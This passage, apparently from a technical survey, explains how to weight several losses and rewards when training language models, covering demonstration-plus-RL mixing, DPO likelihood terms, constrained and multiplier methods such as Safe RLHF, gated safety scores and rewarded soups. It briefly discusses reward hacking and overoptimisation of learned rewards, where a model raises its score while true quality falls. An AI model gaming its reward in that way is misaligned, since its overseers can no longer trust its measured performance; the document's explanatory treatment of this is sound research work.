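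Besides the coefficient γ, the balance between the losses depended on the number of pretraining examples per reinforcement-learning episode and the length of training. With γ unchanged and four pretraining examples per episode, the pretraining loss often rose during training. OpenAI attributes the benefit of more examples to a better estimate of the gradient and settled on eight, which doubled the training time. In runs of 512,000 episodes instead of 256,000, with the same γ, the smallest model started above GPT-3 on both reading tests and ended slightly below it.

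### Demonstrations and reinforcement learning together

Developers often train a model on demonstrations first and switch to reinforcement learning afterwards. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, combined the two in one loss:

(1 − μ) × GRPO loss + μ × supervised loss

The usual two-stage procedure is the special case in which μ is 1 and then drops to 0. The CHORD framework can instead lower μ gradually.

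The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 5,000 demonstrations from DeepSeek-R1 for supervised training and 20,000 other problems for reinforcement learning. The demonstrations averaged 6,132 tokens, while the model's own answers before this training averaged 659. When the model learned from demonstrations alone, its accuracy fell, rose above its starting point, and then slipped as the model overfitted.

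Lowering the weight μ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps gave higher rewards than holding it constant at 0.02, 0.1 or 0.5. Constant values of 0.1 and 0.5 did the most harm, while 0.02 brought no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. The evidence consists of reward curves, with no test scores for the constant weights, and the sweep of three constants is coarse.

CHORD's other version keeps μ at 0.1 but multiplies each token's supervised loss by p(1 − p), where p is the model's current probability for that token. This weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The tool-use results come from a smaller Llama model.

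| Training | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| Best supervised model, then reinforcement learning | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD, falling μ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| CHORD, constant μ with token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

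Lowering μ during training gave better results than two-stage training on mathematics but scored eight points worse on MMLU-Pro. The model also kept the expert's long-winded style, using 6,081 tokens per mathematics answer, compared with 2,444 when trained with the token weights.

A constant μ works once the token weights are added, and the distribution of the weight among tokens seems to matter more than its total. The token weights do reduce the supervised term as a whole. Since p(1 − p) is never above 0.25, a μ of 0.1 acts like at most 0.025, if both versions average over tokens in the same way. But a plain constant of 0.02 has about the same strength, and it barely helped. Distribution also mattered in a variant that gave the most weight to improbable tokens, which cut accuracy on AMC to 34.4 per cent, compared with 55.0 per cent for reinforcement learning alone in the same set-up.

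*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) also replaces the constant weight, but it weights whole demonstrations. It treats supervised training as a policy gradient in which every demonstration earns a reward of 1 and the baseline is 0, then replaces that baseline with the model's current chance of success on the question. A demonstration therefore gets a weight of 0.9 when the model succeeds one time in ten and 0.1 when it succeeds nine times in ten. The supervised term shrinks on each question as the model learns to solve it, even if the model's wording still differs from the expert's.

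Constant weights have also done well. In a preliminary experiment, *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added the supervised and reinforcement-learning losses with equal weights, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B more efficiently than the two-stage procedure. That model was a base model, which had not yet learned a fixed style of answering instructions, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. In their experiments with a constant μ of 0.1, the reward of a base model rose steadily, while a model already trained to follow instructions was unstable. The final method in *SRFT* adjusts the balance according to the policy's entropy and averaged 59.1 per cent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.5 per cent for two-stage training. It also applies a reinforcement-learning loss to the demonstrations, so the gain does not come from the weights alone.

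For tool-using agents, the supervised loss can treat the reasoning and the tool calls in a demonstration differently. *PACT* (2026) multiplies the whole supervised loss by 0.1. As training proceeds, it also supervises less of the reasoning text and lowers the weight on the tool calls. When that inner weight has fallen to 0.5, the overall coefficient on tool calls is 0.05. With Qwen3-4B, *PACT* scored 33.2 on a measure of solved tasks when it supervised both parts, compared with 31.2 for reasoning alone and 27.7 for tool calls alone. This comparison tests which text to supervise, so it does not measure the benefit of fading the supervision.

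### Why a preference loss may need a likelihood term

Because DPO depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, it can make both less probable. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. One small step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

ηβs( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

where s is σ(−gap), which equals 0.5 at the start. The result is negative if g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖². This can happen when the answers share most of their text, so that their gradients point in similar directions, and the rejected answer has the longer gradient. Improbable tokens tend to produce longer gradients, so a rejected answer that the model would seldom write is a plausible case. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either.

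A direct remedy is to add the supervised loss on the preferred answer, −α log π(y⁺|x). The next table shows the change in log-probability at the first step, divided by the learning rate, for an invented case. In this case, β = 0.1, the gradient has length 1 for the preferred answer and 2 for the rejected one, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.8.

| Likelihood weight α | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference between them |
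|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| 0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 0.10 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 0.20 | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

Only values of α between 0.03 and 0.075 make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. When α is above 0.15, the likelihood term raises the probability of the rejected answer more than that of the preferred one, because the two share so much text.

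These values apply to log-probabilities summed over tokens. If the code averages the likelihood term over a 400-token answer, the useful range becomes 12 to 30, so two developers could report very different weights for the same training. In the four-term example, the correctness loss already acts as a likelihood term if it uses the same good solution as the contrastive loss. Its force per token was 0.0025, and that of the contrastive loss was 0.005. With the gradients assumed here, the correctness loss needs 0.6 times the contrastive force, or 0.003, to keep the good solution from losing probability. The good solution would therefore become slightly less probable at first, despite its supervised loss.

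As the DPO loss falls, its pull weakens relative to the likelihood term's. With DPO alone, the gap can always grow further. If the gradients in the example stayed the same, a likelihood weight of 0.05 would stop the gap at about 1.6, where the likelihood term's tendency to narrow it balances DPO's tendency to widen it. The likelihood weight then controls how strongly the model separates the two answers, as well as whether the preferred one keeps its probability.

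### Losses on internal representations

A contrastive loss can also act on a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces when the model processes a text. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) compares these representations between prompts that call for a behaviour, such as honesty, and reference prompts that do not. A linear model fitted to the difference gives a direction that researchers can use to monitor or change the behaviour.

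Training that changes representations usually needs a second term to protect the rest of the model. Let h be the current representation of a text and h₀ the one that the original model produced. A simple two-part loss is

a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on the texts to change + b × ‖h − h₀‖² on the texts to preserve

The first loss term stops contributing a gradient when the new representation is at right angles to the old one. The second term is zero before training and grows as the representations of texts that should stay the same change. Both gradients are exactly zero at the start, because the similarity is at its maximum and the distance is at its minimum, so training needs some randomness, such as dropout, to start.

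A one-parameter example shows how sensitive the result is to fixed weights. Suppose that a turn of θ radians in the representation of the texts to change also moves the representation of the other texts by 0.5θ. With a = 1, the representation turns the full 90° when the preserving weight b is 1, stops at about 65° when b is 1.6, and doesn't turn at all when b is 3. A developer who starts with a high b to be safe may therefore see no change and conclude that the method has failed.

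A schedule avoids this by starting with nearly all the weight on the changing part of the loss and gradually shifting it towards the preserving part, so the model can move away from its starting point before the preserving part restrains it. But in the one-parameter example, a schedule that ended at b = 3 would undo the whole change if training went on long enough. A schedule gives a lasting benefit only if the network can restore its behaviour on the texts it should preserve without undoing the change on the others. The final weights and the number of steps spent on them therefore need tuning as much as the starting weights do.

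### Several preference losses at once

Two preference losses have the same units and functional form, so their weights are easier to compare, but the preferences may conflict. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. Each objective had its own DPO loss on the same pairs of summaries. In 60 per cent of the 92,858 examples, the better summary was the longer one, so no training step can lower both losses on those pairs. Any joint improvement has to come from the remaining pairs or from features that separate quality from length.

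Their method, RACO, keeps the weights that the user sets and alters the update. It builds on CAGrad, which moves the combined gradient towards the objective that would improve least:

1. Compute each loss's gradient and their weighted sum, g₀, using the user's weights.
2. Find the correction weights that CAGrad would use. They add up to 1.
3. Reduce any correction weight that exceeds the user's weight for that objective to the user's weight.
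4. Add the corrected mixture of gradients to g₀, rescaled to a fixed fraction c of g₀'s length.

The third step is new and addresses a weakness of CAGrad, which can favour an objective that the user considers minor. The next table shows an invented case in which quality has a weight of 0.8 and brevity 0.2. The quality gradient has length 1, the brevity gradient has length 2, the cosine between them is −0.5, and c is 0.4.

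| Method | Change in quality loss | Change in brevity loss | Equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | −0.60η | 0.00η | 0.80, 0.20 |
| CAGrad | −0.53η | −0.53η | 0.71, 0.29 |
| RACO | −0.72η | −0.32η | 0.75, 0.25 |

CAGrad improves both losses equally, although the user wanted quality to count four times as much. RACO partly restores that preference. It lowers even the quality loss more than the weighted sum does, because its step is 35 per cent longer. As with the earlier gradient methods, a weighted sum with slightly different weights would move in the same direction.

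Chen and colleagues compared RACO with a plain weighted sum of DPO losses and with AMoPO, another method that needs no reward model. They used five pairs of weights, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8. For summarisation, they trained Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. RACO gave the best trade-off curves on both models, and with a quality weight of 0.8 on the Llama model, it was the only method that improved both quality and brevity. These results are based on the gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected summaries, which can widen even if the preferred summaries become less probable. RACO also did better in a separate test, in which two judge models scored newly written summaries for quality and faithfulness to the source.

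The results on safety were less clear. Chen and colleagues trained four versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3, each with 4 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless, and used GPT-5.1 to compare the answers. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53 and 77 per cent of comparisons against the two other methods. At equal weights, it won between 47 and 71 per cent, with less than half in three of the eight match-ups. The percentages are consistent with a test of 166 prompts. If that was the size, a win rate between about 42 and 58 per cent is compatible with no difference.

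Chen and colleagues prove that any point to which RACO converges is Pareto-stationary, the condition at which MGDA stops, and is also a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss. Training on the weighted sum could therefore also stop at any trade-off RACO converges to. RACO's advantage must come from reaching a better stationary point or progressing faster in a run of limited length. RACO also adds a parameter to tune, c, which they chose separately for groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8. A sweep of learning rates and more closely spaced weights for the plain sum would show how much of the advantage remains.

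### When a weight has to change

A saturating loss usually needs no schedule to make room for the others, because its gradient shrinks as the model learns. If another term later undoes what it taught, the gradient grows again. In DPO, this happens because the gap between the preferred and rejected answers narrows and σ(−gap) rises, and in policy-gradient training, because wrong answers reappear in groups that had all been right. Raising the coefficient of a saturated term is an inefficient way to get more from it. At a DPO gap of 5, the coefficient would have to be 75 times as large to restore the gradient to its starting size, whereas new pairs that the model does not yet rank correctly would restore it at once.

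The case for changing a weight is stronger when its loss term keeps influencing the model after it has stopped being useful. The clearest example is training on demonstrations written in a style unlike the model's own. Zhang and colleagues' instruction-trained model could learn the expert's methods early on, but a constant supervised weight kept penalising any phrase the expert would not have used. Lowering μ on a schedule removed this pressure over time, while the token weights removed it token by token and also preserved more of the model's general ability. Constant weights did not cause this problem with a base model, which had less of a style to lose.

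Zhang and colleagues also tried adjusting μ according to the model's progress. On the tool-use task, they set μ to a threshold minus the average reward, and to zero once the reward passed the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 78.1 per cent, slightly better than the 77.6 per cent from the preset decline. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced accuracy to 75.6 per cent, below the 77.1 per cent from reinforcement learning without any demonstrations. The rule removed the need to choose a schedule, but the threshold had to be tuned as carefully as the weight it replaced.

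## Experiments that replace fixed weights with limits, gates or later choices

Zhang and colleagues tried a threshold that determines the supervised weight from a target result, an average reward of 0.5. In several other methods, the developer also specifies something other than a weight. Some methods limit one of the losses, some score an answer as a whole by rules other than a sum, and some postpone the choice until after training.

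### How a limit produces its own weight

Instead of weighting L₂, a developer can state the highest value of L₂ that is acceptable:

minimise L₁(θ) subject to L₂(θ) ≤ ε

A common way to solve this with gradient descent is to train on L₁ + λ(L₂ − ε). Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts. Each step makes two updates:

θ ← θ − η(∇L₁ + λ∇L₂)

λ ← max(0, λ + α(L₂ − ε))

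While L₂ is above the limit, λ rises, and training gives L₂ more weight. Once L₂ is below the limit, λ falls, and if λ reaches zero, L₂ has no influence on training. The next table shows the updates on the convex front L₁ = θ², L₂ = (1 − θ)², with a limit of 0.09 on L₂ and step sizes of η = 0.1 and α = 1.

| Updates made | θ | L₁ | L₂ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 1.82 |
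| 4 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 2.67 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 2.33 |

The final λ is 0.7/0.3, the ratio of the fixed weights that gave the same solution earlier. On a convex front, fixed weights can therefore reach every trade-off that a limit can. But a limit lets developers state the goal in meaningful units. A team can discuss whether 2 per cent of answers may contain a false report, but can hardly discuss whether honesty should have a weight of 1.7. The limit also needs no adjustment when L₁ is rescaled. If someone doubles L₁, the final λ doubles and the model stays the same.

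Choosing the limit can still be difficult. In the four-term example, the honesty loss starts at 0.90 nats per token. With a limit of 1.0, λ would stay at zero and the model would get no honesty training. If the limit were lower than the model could reach, λ would keep rising and the honesty loss would eventually dominate the other terms. Few developers could say what 0.5 nats per token means in practice, so limits have the largest advantage over fixed weights for quantities that are easier to interpret, such as error rates.

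### Oscillation and damping

In a follow-up to their post on tuning, Degrave and Korshunova show that the two updates fail on a concave front. λ keeps growing while L₂ is above the limit, so λ is still large when L₂ falls below the limit. Training keeps lowering L₂ until λ returns to zero. It then lowers only L₁, L₂ rises above the limit again, and the cycle repeats. A researcher who stops the run at a good moment can still report a good result, and Degrave and Korshunova think this helps explain why the method appears in so many papers.

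Calculating the right multiplier in advance doesn't help. On the front L₁ = sin θ, L₂ = cos θ, the multiplier for the balanced point is 1, but training with fixed equal weights moves to one end of the front. In Degrave and Korshunova's demonstration, some runs with a precalculated multiplier ended with the limit broken.

John Platt and Alan Barr published a remedy in 1988, which Degrave and Korshunova have revived. In the update of θ, it replaces the weight λ with

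λ + c(L₂ − ε)

where c is a damping constant. The weight now depends on the current excess as well as on the accumulated one. With λ = 1, c = 10 and a limit of 0.71, the weight on L₂ is 2 when L₂ is 0.81 and zero when L₂ is 0.61. The push ends soon after L₂ passes the limit, even though λ has barely fallen, and in their demonstrations the run settles on both convex and concave fronts.

Degrave and Korshunova say c affects only how fast training settles. In the sine and cosine example, this is true only when c is above a minimum. With small steps, training settles at the balanced point if c is greater than about 2.8, but a limit of 0.9 on L₂ requires c to be greater than 12, so the value of 10 in their code would be too low for that limit. They recommend the damped method wherever developers now use a weighted sum, but their evidence is again a small constructed example.

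### A limit on harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the multiplier method to language models. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or harmful. From these judgements, one model learned a helpfulness reward and another learned a cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. Training maximised the average reward while keeping the average cost plus a constant, d, at or below zero. The combined loss was divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so at λ = 3 the reward had a weight of 0.25 and the cost a weight of 0.75.

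The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and human judges rated the final model more helpful. This improvement can't all be attributed to the multiplier, because each round added new human judgements, and from the second round on the researchers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and added them to the training data.

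A more direct test compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one goal but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred those from Safe RLHF on balance. Only those two weights were in the useful range, so testing more values in that range might have found a fixed weight that matched Safe RLHF. The comparison also didn't include a run with the weight fixed at the multiplier's average. In the GradNorm experiment on images of rooms, fixing the weights at their averages worked about as well as letting them move.

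Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ, so λ can approach zero but never reach it. Degrave and Korshunova advise against such schemes because a term that meets its limit should have no influence. The update also changes λ more slowly when λ is small. For the same excess cost, λ grows about a hundred times more slowly at 0.1 than at 1.

Later work has focused on what the limit guarantees. *Safe RLHF* started from a requirement that every answer be harmless, but used a limit on average harm instead because the stricter requirement was too hard to train. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that nothing guarantees how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit, and proposes a constraint that holds with high probability.

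Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that an average also lets very safe answers compensate for harmful ones. For example, a model that gives nine answers with a harm score of −2 and one with a score of 10 has an average of −0.8, so it satisfies a limit of zero by a wider margin than a model whose ten answers all score −0.5. A weighted sum has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the average reward of the worst share α of answers to each prompt, a measure called conditional value at risk. They train one model that accepts α as an input, so the operator can choose how cautious it should be. They report that it performs comparably to models trained for a single α. But someone still has to choose α, and a small value makes training noisier because few sampled answers fall in the worst share, only about one in 20 at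 α = 0.05.

### When a higher reward stops meaning higher quality

A limit can also cap a reward. A learned reward only approximates what people want, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) examined how optimising a single learned reward too far eventually worsens performance on the true objective. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that aggressive optimisation against an imperfect reward inevitably harms quality once the model has moved far enough from its reference.

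With several rewards, the point at which quality starts to fall can depend on the other rewards. In an invented example, quality is x + y − x² − y² − xy, where x and y are two reward scores. The −xy term represents a flaw the rewards share, such as favouring long answers. If x increases while y stays at 0, quality peaks at x = 0.5. If both increase together, it peaks at x = y = 0.33. A developer who measured each peak separately and trained to 0.5 on both would get a quality of 0.25, compared with 0.33 at the joint peak.

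Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, found such a shift in a real model. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured overlap with a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as informing or asking. They scored quality as the average of six other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on one reward at a time, quality rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and it peaked at a different pair of scores than the separate peaks had suggested.

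Moskovitz and colleagues used the peak as a target. Their most successful version kept the model as close as possible to its starting point, measured by KL divergence, while holding both rewards at their targets of 0.23 for overlap and 0.48 for intent. Its multipliers could turn negative, which pushed a reward back down if it overshot its target. This version ended with higher quality than PPO with fixed weights, even though they had used ten runs to choose those weights, as many as they had used to find the targets. It also remained more stable when they trained three times as long, whereas the best fixed weights depend on when training stops.

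The targets had to be accurate. Raising or lowering them by 10 per cent reduced the final quality, as did using the separate peaks instead of the joint one. Another version, which maximised the weighted rewards under a ceiling for each, did worse, and its multipliers sometimes fluctuated widely. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over training, not for the last one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this with a modified update for training under minimum scores.

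The experiment used an automatic quality measure and a small model, so it supports the claim that the peak moves better than the claim that constrained training suits current models. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a single language-model reward. It located the peak several times and used the most conservative estimate, which suggests that one measurement was not reliable enough.

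A fair argument for fixed weights is that all these methods replace one number with several: the limit, the step size of the multiplier and often a damping constant. Moskovitz and colleagues also had to measure true quality to find their targets, and a developer could use the same measurements to tune a weight. They found a way to search for the targets within a single run of twice the usual length, but only with two rewards and a small range of reachable targets. Developers already accept the extra settings in PPO, though, where implementations often use what amounts to a multiplier method, raising the KL coefficient when the divergence is above a target and lowering it when the divergence is below.

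### Gates, priority orders and products

Unlike the limits above, which apply to averages, a gate applies to each answer and gives it no credit for a second goal unless it meets the first. Liu and colleagues used a gate in the GDPO experiments when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. A strict priority order limits the second goal further, using it only to break ties on the first. Another option is to multiply the scores, so that a low score on either goal pulls down the total. OpenAI's safe-completions work (2025) multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score.

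The next table shows scores for three invented answers to a dangerous request. With the gate, an answer's score equals its helpfulness score if its safety score is at least 0.8, and zero otherwise.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal-weight sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| General safety information | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
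| Bare refusal | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The sum ranks the dangerous instructions first, while the product and the gate rank the safety information first. If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the dangerous one would have an advantage of 1.22 under the sum, 0.14 under the product and −0.71 under the gate. A strict priority for safety would rank the bare refusal first, even though it gives the user no help.

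A weighted sum also selects the safety information, but only if safety has between 52 and 57 per cent of the weight. Below that range it selects the dangerous instructions, and above it the refusal. The product of helpfulness and safety, h × s, selects the safety information without tuning because its trade-off between the two scores varies with the answer. Its gradient is s∇h + h∇s, so each score acts as the weight on the other. For an answer with a safety of 0.1, extra helpfulness raises the product only a tenth as much as it would for a perfectly safe one.

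Multiplying the scores involves hidden numerical choices. A developer could raise either score to a power to give it more influence, so multiplying the plain scores amounts to choosing a power of 1 for both. The product also depends on where each scale starts. If the safety judge used a scale from 0.5 to 1, the dangerous answer would score 0.55 for safety, and its product of 0.55 would beat the safety information's 0.19. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, adding a constant to one reward never changes the ranking. The product in the table treats the two goals alike, so the refusal, which has no helpfulness, scores below the dangerous instructions.

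A gate needs a threshold and a reliable way to tell which answers meet it. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model misclassified about one answer in seven, labeling safe ones harmful or harmful ones safe. A gate with that error rate would give no reward to many good answers and full reward to some harmful ones. Early in training, a model may also fail the gate on every attempt and get no signal, whereas a weighted sum would still reward partial progress.

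A priority order can also apply to the training steps instead of the scores. In one method that Degrave and Korshunova describe, the algorithm takes steps on L₂ until L₂ meets the limit, and only then takes a step on L₁. This works on concave fronts. But each return to L₂ can undo the progress on L₁, and the easiest way to satisfy the limit may lead to a region where L₁ has almost no gradient. The method also works poorly with small batches, because L₂ can violate the limit on one batch even when the model meets it on average.

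### Choosing the trade-off after training

Limits and gates still require a decision before training. Rewarded soups, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, postpone that decision until after training. The developer trains one model per reward and then takes a weighted average of their parameters, θ = w₁θ₁ + … + wₘθₘ. The developer can change the weighting by computing a new average, without further training. Averaging two models' parameters equally may not produce behaviour halfway between theirs, so experiments need to measure how close the averaged models come to models trained for each weighting.

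He, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Llama-2 in *One Model for All*. They also tested their own alternative, a single model that reads the desired weights at the start of the prompt, and RiC, which puts target rewards in the prompt and uses supervised training. The table gives the hypervolume that each method's solutions dominate for two pairs of goals.

| Method | Models trained per pair | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
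|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for each weighting | 5 | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded soups | 2 | 6.10 | 8.91 |
| RiC | 1 | 6.69 | 9.26 |
| Model conditioned on the weights | 1 | 14.18 | 10.22 |

Rewarded soups came within 10 per cent of retraining on the first pair and within 2 per cent on the second. The comparison somewhat favours the soups, because He and colleagues evaluated 11 weightings for them and only five for retraining, and extra solutions can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it.

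The conditioned model's result on humour and helpfulness is harder to attribute to conditioning. With the same KL penalty, no model can beat one fully optimised for a given weighting, so a hypervolume twice as large suggests that the retraining runs stopped far from their optimum. The scores also come from reward models, not from people. The evidence that users could control the model is better. Across all the weightings tested, each increase in the weight on a goal shifted the balance between the two average rewards towards that goal, and He and colleagues saw no obvious loss of quality at weightings outside the training set.

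Their objective sums the rewards and adds a penalty when the average rewards differ from the numbers the user requested, so a user who requests 0.7 and 0.3 is partly asking for those scores. This helps where a sum alone would drive the model to an extreme. In a simple game where a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, policies trained on nine weighted sums often concentrated on one of the two, while the conditioned policy followed the requested mix. However, the penalty would also apply to a model that exceeded the request by scoring 0.9 on both goals.

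Kim and colleagues train a portfolio, a small set of models that together cover every weighting. Their algorithm, PALM, goes through a grid of possible weights and trains a new model only where the existing ones might fall short. It can judge this without training because the best achievable value at an intermediate weighting is never above the average of the best values on either side. If the best values at the two extremes are 0.9 and 0.8, the best at equal weights is at most 0.85. If an existing model scores 0.82 there, training another could gain at most 0.03.

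| Task | Rewards | Weightings in the grid | Weightings optimised | Models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6 to 13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer (answer quality) | 4 | 14,911 | 11 to 12 | 5 |

In the safety and assistant experiments, Kim and colleagues combined existing models during text generation instead of training new ones. Measured by the worst loss compared with a separately optimised model, PALM's portfolios generally did better than equally large portfolios with evenly spaced weights, although the evenly spaced ones used fewer optimisation runs. Even spacing can include a model that adds little because it behaves almost like another. On one safety question, equal weights gave almost the same answer as putting all the weight on one reward, while a 70 to 30 split gave a different one. The 14,911 runs on HelpSteer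 are not a realistic alternative, since no developer would sweep so fine a grid.

Two other proposals leave the choice of trade-off until the model is used. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the model's parameters frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, train a small additional network to pick the weights for each prompt. They train it on answers that people preferred, and assume that the goals on which an answer scores highly are the ones that matter for its prompt. But if nearly every answer is safe, a high safety score is little evidence of how much safety matters. Converting scores to weights also requires tuning a constant. With scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 60 and 40 per cent if the constant is 1, and 98 and 2 per cent if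 it is 0.1.

The best argument for choosing later is the one Roijers and colleagues made about the train line, that people judge actual alternatives better than hypothetical exchange rates. A developer can read answers from five models and pick one without having to put a number on how much honesty matters relative to other goals. This approach requires more evaluation, because each model in a portfolio needs its own safety tests, and a model with continuously adjustable weights has more settings than anyone can test. Most of these methods also still train on weighted sums, so they share the problems of scale and spread that arise when rewards are added. An adjustable weight on honesty may be undesirable in itself, because a user could turn it down to zero.

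## Measurements that show one term dominating

Limits, gates and portfolios change how a developer sets a trade-off, but the developer still has to check what trade-off training produces. The total loss is a poor guide. In this invented continuation of the four-term example, the total loss falls throughout the run.

| Quantity | Weight | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness loss | 1 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
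| Honesty loss | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy-gradient "loss" | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Total loss | | 2.17 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Solutions that the checker accepts | | 30% | 42% | 35% |

Meanwhile, the honesty loss rises by 0.20 nats per token, so the typical probability of a token in a truthful report drops from 41 to 33 per cent. This rise isn't visible in the total loss because the correctness loss falls by more. The checker also accepts fewer solutions in the second half of the run, which isn't visible in the total either because the logged value of the policy-gradient term is always near zero.

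A sum of rewards can mislead in the same way. In the Japanese translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, GRPO raised the sum of the Llama model's two scores from 1.32 to 1.50 while translation accuracy fell.

### Records that cost almost nothing

The easiest check is to plot each term separately, without its weight and in its own units. For a loss, this means plotting its average on held-out examples, and for a policy-gradient term, the average of each reward. One term may be dominating if its curve improves while another stays flat or gets worse. The curves don't show the cause, however, and a term's curve can also be flat because the model has already learned it or will learn it later. In the tool-calling run by He and colleagues, the format reward rose mainly after correctness had levelled off, so a developer who looked at step 20 could have wrongly concluded that format was being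 neglected.

The developer can use the same records to plot two losses against each other, with one point per checkpoint. Degrave and Korshunova say that researchers hardly ever draw this plot. If one term dominates, the points move towards low values of that loss while the other loss stays high. When the developer repeats the run with several weights, the end points may form two clusters, each with one loss low and the other high. Four terms need six such plots, one for each pair, and a trade-off among three terms may not be visible in any of them.

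Akhter, Fährmann and colleagues (2024) warn in *Common Pitfalls to Avoid While Using Multiobjective Optimization in Machine Learning* against judging the shape of a front on logarithmic axes. The convex front √L₁ + √L₂ = 1 contains the points (0.81, 0.01), (0.25, 0.25) and (0.01, 0.81). On logarithmic axes, the middle point lies above the line between the other two, so the front looks concave. Akhter and colleagues also advise checking that the runs have converged and that the loss terms conflict. They found that the network in an earlier digit-classification study could learn both tasks at once, so there was almost no trade-off between them.

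When several rewards are combined into one advantage, a developer can also log every reward for every output, then compute each reward's spread within each group and its correlation with the final advantage. If one reward dominates, its correlation is near 1 and the others are near zero or negative. When Ichihara and colleagues trained Sarashina, a Japanese language model, with GRPO, the readability reward had a larger spread than the accuracy reward throughout training, and accuracy fell as readability rose.

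The correlation between a reward and the advantage is a noisy estimate when the group is small. With 16 outputs per group, a reward unrelated to the advantage typically shows a correlation of about 0.26 in one direction or the other. Averaging over 64 prompts reduces this error to about 0.03. The measurement doesn't apply to supervised or contrastive losses, because they have no advantage.

### Gradient size per term

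Comparing all four terms requires their gradients. The training code computes each term's gradient with a separate backward pass, then multiplies the gradient's length by the term's weight. The gradient lengths below are invented.

| Term | Gradient length | Weight | Weighted length | Share of the summed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Honesty | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 4% |
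| Contrastive | 4.00 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 35% |
| Policy-gradient | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 43% |

The contrastive term has a tenth of the correctness term's weight but twice its share, because its gradient is 20 times as long. The honesty term has the same weight as correctness but a quarter of its share. These shares only approximate effective weights, because gradients can reinforce or cancel one another. If all four gradients are at right angles to one another, correctness contributes 9 per cent of the squared length of the update, honesty 1 per cent, the contrastive term 35 per cent and the remaining term 55 per cent.

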